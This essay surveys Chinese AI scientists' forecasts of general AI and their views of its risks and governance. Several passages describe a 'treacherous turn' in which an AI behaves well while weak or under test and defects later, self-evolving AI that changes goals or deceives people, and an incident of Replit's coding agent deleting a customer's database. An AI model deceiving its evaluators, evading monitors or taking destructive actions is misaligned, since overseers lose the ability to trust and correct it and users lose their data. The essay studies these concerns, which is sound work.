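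Zhang Bo thinks people have already lost control of AI. He means that neural networks make unpredictable mistakes, such as taking a mountain for a dog, not that AI is rebelling. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay based mostly on Chinese sources, quotes a speech he gave in Wuzhen in 2022. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

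Zhang separates deliberate abuse of AI (滥用) from accidental misuse (误用) because they need different remedies. He wants laws and public pressure to stop abuse, such as a criminal faking a relative's voice to get money. For misuse, such as a hospital relying on a faulty diagnostic system, he recommends strict evaluation, supervision from research to use, and plans for putting things right afterwards. In 2022 he considered deepfake fraud (using realistic fake images, video or sound) a serious danger, but dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons.

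He has also warned of a longer-term risk of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识), which Logogram takes to mean something like lasting goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. He expects that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, so he wants such machines restricted and regulated. He has repeatedly called for international cooperation and for standards that serve all of humanity.

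Zhang does not think that better engineering can remove the problem entirely, because he holds that machines need some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, and so "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'". His 2020 review with colleagues calls the joining of symbolic AI and neural networks the necessary path (必经之路) for AI, with the aim of safe, trustworthy and reliable technology. That aim is in tension with his view of control, but the two are compatible if "reliable" means that the machine does not mistake a mountain for a dog, and "control" means that it does whatever people tell it. In that case, third-generation AI might make machines more dependable without making them obedient.

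Zhang has given no date for AGI. The closest he has come was to say in January 2026 that machines able to bear responsibility do not exist and would be very hard to build. As Logogram points out, he also has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI.

### Huang Tiejun's forecast for 2045

Huang has been forecasting machine intelligence longer than most of his colleagues. According to Logogram, he argued in 2015 that nothing fundamental prevents engineers from building a "superbrain" by approximating the human brain physically or virtually. He thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans, and expected AGI on analogue hardware in about 2045. In 2024 he predicted that in 20 years AI would perceive the world as people do, do everything they can, and work orders of magnitude faster. His forecast date has moved by a year at most, even though large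 language models arrived in between.

The date leaves little room for delay in his preferred route of copying the brain. His group expected a detailed map of the human brain by about 2039. Even if it arrived on time, engineers would have only about six years to turn it into a working machine.

More recently, Huang seems to have become more confident about large models. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* (2026), subtitled "The Path to AGI Has Been Found", discusses a BAAI model, described in *Nature* in February, that handles text, images and video by predicting the next token. This extends the basic training method of LLMs to other kinds of data and does not involve brain emulation. Huang has always counted large models as one of three paths, so this is consistent with his earlier position, but his 2045 forecast may no longer depend on a map of the brain.

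He has high hopes for such machines. In 2015 he thought a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He has since described AGI as a future "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation that would help with climate change and go into space.

### Can people control a stronger intelligence?

Huang's most detailed answer to this question is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which he wrote with six others, including Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University. It attributes the danger to models that people cannot explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines with a consciousness of their own, which may be uncontrollable. Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites the paper as an early sign of concern about advanced AI among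 China's leading scientists.

According to the paper, people can control an AI while it is weak, but an AGI that improves itself could write its own rules of development and move far beyond what people understand. Once it surpassed them in every ability and was conscious, they could not tell whether it would go on obeying. The paper calls this moment the "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough.

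Testing the AI early on would not settle the matter, because an AGI can choose a strategy to suit its situation. Some invented numbers show the problem. If a system behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, the usual statistical reasoning is

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If a system had more than about a 0.3 per cent chance of behaving harmfully on any one occasion, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. This reasoning holds only if the tests resemble later use. A system that behaves well because it is being tested, or because it is still weak, could pass them all and still behave harmfully later.

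Liu and colleagues propose explicit rules to limit what the AGI may do and a separate monitor to interrupt any action that departs from acceptable values. They would also have designers choose its motives before it becomes too capable to correct. They consider human values the hardest part, because evolution produced them over millions of years in a particular kind of brain. They conclude that reproducing this process would require emulating a whole brain. This gives Huang's route a safety advantage, because a faithful copy of a human brain might come with human values.

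But the paper also uses a brain-like computer as an example of a system nobody can explain. If such a machine diagnosed patients, doctors could judge its reliability only from statistics, without knowing which factors it had used. An emulated brain might therefore have human values and still be as hard to understand as a person.

The paper ends by recommending that people control AGI so that it serves them only passively and does not learn on its own initiative. That would rule out much of what the Chinese critics of scaling want, including BIGAI's agents, which choose their own tasks, and Huang's embodied models, which learn by trial and reward. Logogram finds parts of the paper unclear and perhaps confused. Huang was one of seven authors, so it is uncertain how far he would defend each recommendation.

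His public advice to policymakers has been less strict. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In a mid-2025 interview he claimed that the letter was why GPT-5 had not yet appeared, which Logogram considers implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview he argued for strengthening defences rather than slowing development, saying that one should build stronger shields instead of blunting a spear because it is too sharp.

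Huang has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, although he doubted that this was realistic. BAAI, which he chairs, has not done so itself. According to Logogram, BAAI does not produce much research on AI safety.

### Zeng Yi's call to slow down

Zeng expressed his concerns most fully in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, which appeared in English on 13 February as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He gave no date for the arrival of general AI. His team's 2022 plan for brain-like AI infrastructure runs to at least 2042 but does not give one either.

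In the interview, Zeng distinguishes AGI, a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has many good uses, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect. He thinks superintelligence would resemble a living thing, with its own consciousness and many thoughts that people could not understand. He says people hope it will be "superaltruistic", but that it might turn out "super-malevolent".

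A general AI would not need to be malevolent to do great harm, because its abilities could turn even a small difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. Suppose an AI measures public health by how few people have a diagnosis. In one clinic, it might discourage a few patients from seeing a doctor. If it ran a country's health service, the same error could leave millions untreated.

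Zeng expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, the current method of teaching models values, to fail with a superintelligence. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The method depends on people telling good answers from bad ones, which becomes harder as the model comes to understand more than they do. He proposes instead the moral development described in his safety argument. But he accepts that the ordinary cycle of attack, defence and evaluation can deal with nearer-term problems such as leaked data and disinformation.

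He wants countries to avoid an arms race and create an effective international institution to coordinate AI governance. He supports the scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that the United Nations General Assembly decided to set up in August 2025. He thinks the countries with the most advanced AI have the greatest duty to prevent its reckless development. He says it is "better to slow down a bit" than to pursue quick success that might put humanity in an irreversible position.

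This is milder than the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute proposed in October 2025, which would ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters as different as Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon. Zeng said at the time that nobody had solid evidence or a practical method for making superintelligence safe, which is close to the institute's reasoning. In the *China Daily* excerpts, he neither endorses a ban nor says whether he signed.

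Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, lists him too.

Participants in the meetings have proposed "red lines", things that AI systems must never do. In his slides, Zeng treats keeping human control as one such line and adds that people need red lines too. His example of human conduct to question is a person who controlled three simulated aircraft at once through a link to the brain. Zeng's ultimate aim, however, is a society in which people and AI live as partners. He contrasts this with seeing AI as a tool, and with seeing it as a competitor or enemy, which he thinks is the view of most Western countries.

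### Zhang Yaqin's ten to twenty years

By comparison, Zhang Yaqin, the former Baidu president, thinks ChatGPT showed the way to AGI. In the 2024 essay from his institute, Tsinghua AIR, he wrote that the goal might still be ten or even twenty years away. He regards ChatGPT as the first system to pass the Turing test, while Zeng questions whether behaving intelligently is enough. Zhang has since estimated that AI for the physical world will need about five years to have its own "ChatGPT moment" (Ge, 2026, *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*).

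Zhang Yaqin is optimistic about LLMs but also worried about their risks. Like Zhu, he compares AI to nuclear weapons, but he does so to show how dangerous large models might become. He wants companies and research funders to spend 10 per cent of their AI investment on studying the risks. He also wants governments to require registration of systems above certain levels of ability, set red lines, and be able to shut down any system that crosses one, along with all its copies.

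In April 2026 he and other scientists signed a statement in London about attacks that use AI. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that groups with limited technical skill might within a year gain some of the cyberattack methods that states use, and they also addressed biological misuse. They took AI's use as a weapon far more seriously than Zhang Bo had in 2022.

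| Scientist | Date for general AI | Main route | Main fears | What he asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | None given | Value-driven agents | China falling behind; public distrust of large models | A national programme like "two bombs, one satellite" |
| Zhang Bo | None given | Joining knowledge and data | Unpredictable networks, fraud, accidents; later, machines smarter than people | Laws against abuse, supervision, international standards |
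| Huang Tiejun | About 2045 | Large models, embodiment and brain emulation | Superhuman AI that stops obeying | A six-month pause (2023); stronger defences (2025) |
| Zeng Yi | None given | Brain-like minds | Superintelligence whose goals differ from people's | An international institution, slower development |
| Zhang Yaqin | 2034 to 2044 | Large models, extended to robots and living bodies | Misuse, loss of control, threats to human survival | Registration, red lines, shutdown |

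### Does doubt about LLMs mean a longer wait?

The two available dates only slightly support the idea that people who think LLMs are a dead end expect AGI later. Huang's date of about 2045 is a year after the end of Zhang Yaqin's range, and Huang had chosen it by 2015, so doubts about LLMs cannot have been the reason.

Doubt about one route lengthens the wait only if the others are slow. Let a be the chance that LLMs lead to general AI by 2040 and b the chance that some other design does. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

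P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With invented figures, someone who believes in LLMs might set a at 0.5 and b at 0.1, which gives 0.55. A doubter with no fast alternative might set them at 0.05 and 0.1, which gives about 0.15. A doubter who trusts his own design might set them at 0.05 and 0.5, which gives about 0.53, almost the same as the believer's result.

Zhang Bo and Zeng seem to doubt scaling without having a fast alternative. Zhang expects the next level of machine to be very hard to build, and Zeng planned for decades of work. Zhu seems to trust his own design more. His institute already calls Tongtong a general intelligent agent and compares it to a child of five or six. Although he rejects LLMs, he has asked the state to hurry.

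### Does faith in a design reduce worry?

A scientist who thinks his own design is safe may worry less about general AI. This explanation fits Zhu best. He treats the fear of AI mainly as a problem of large models and presents value-driven agents as the solution. His 2023 proposal describes general AI as being as important as the atomic bomb, but concentrates on building it first.

Huang's 2021 paper suggests that brain emulation may be the only way to give a machine human values, but warns that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe by default. Zhang Bo expects third-generation AI to be more trustworthy, but thinks that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

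Zeng is the clearest counterexample. He is as committed to a design as Zhu, believing that only AI modelled on the brain and its evolution can be truly beneficial, yet he is the most worried of the four. His slides include both his group's work on evolving networks and the fear that a self-evolving AI will change its goals or deceive people. His commitment may even add to his fear, because anyone who thinks that copying the brain's mechanisms can give a machine a self has to take seriously the possibility that it will have a will of its own. He also has reason to distrust powerful systems that have not gone through the moral development he considers necessary.

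### If LLMs are only tools

Scientists who regard LLMs as tools that do not think might worry less about the models rebelling than about people abusing them or trusting them too much. Zhang Bo's warnings in 2022 about fraud, accidents and unpredictable networks fit this explanation. So does Zhu's emphasis on trust, although he worries more that people trust large models too little than too much. Zeng's views fit it in part, because in his slides he asks what to do about potentially very risky machines that seem intelligent but are not.

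Zeng nevertheless fears superintelligence most. He can consistently regard today's chatbots as unthinking and expect later systems to have minds. Zhang Bo similarly combines concerns about current and future systems. The view that LLMs are tools explains these scientists' fears about the systems people use now, but not their expectations of more advanced ones.

People can also fear misuse without holding this view. Zhang Yaqin, who thinks LLMs are leading towards AGI, warns about election fakes, cyberattacks and risks to human survival. A tool that acts on its own can do harm without wanting anything, as Replit's coding agent did when it deleted a customer's database.

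The scientists' professional roles may explain their views on timelines and risk as much as their theories do. Zhu was addressing a political body and asking for a national programme, while Zeng directs a centre for the ethics and governance of AI. Logogram warns that prominent Chinese scientists generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines in public, though they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. Zeng's call to slow down was compatible with official policy. In the same interview, he praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its emphasis on coordinating development with safety, and he did not name any Chinese project that should stop.
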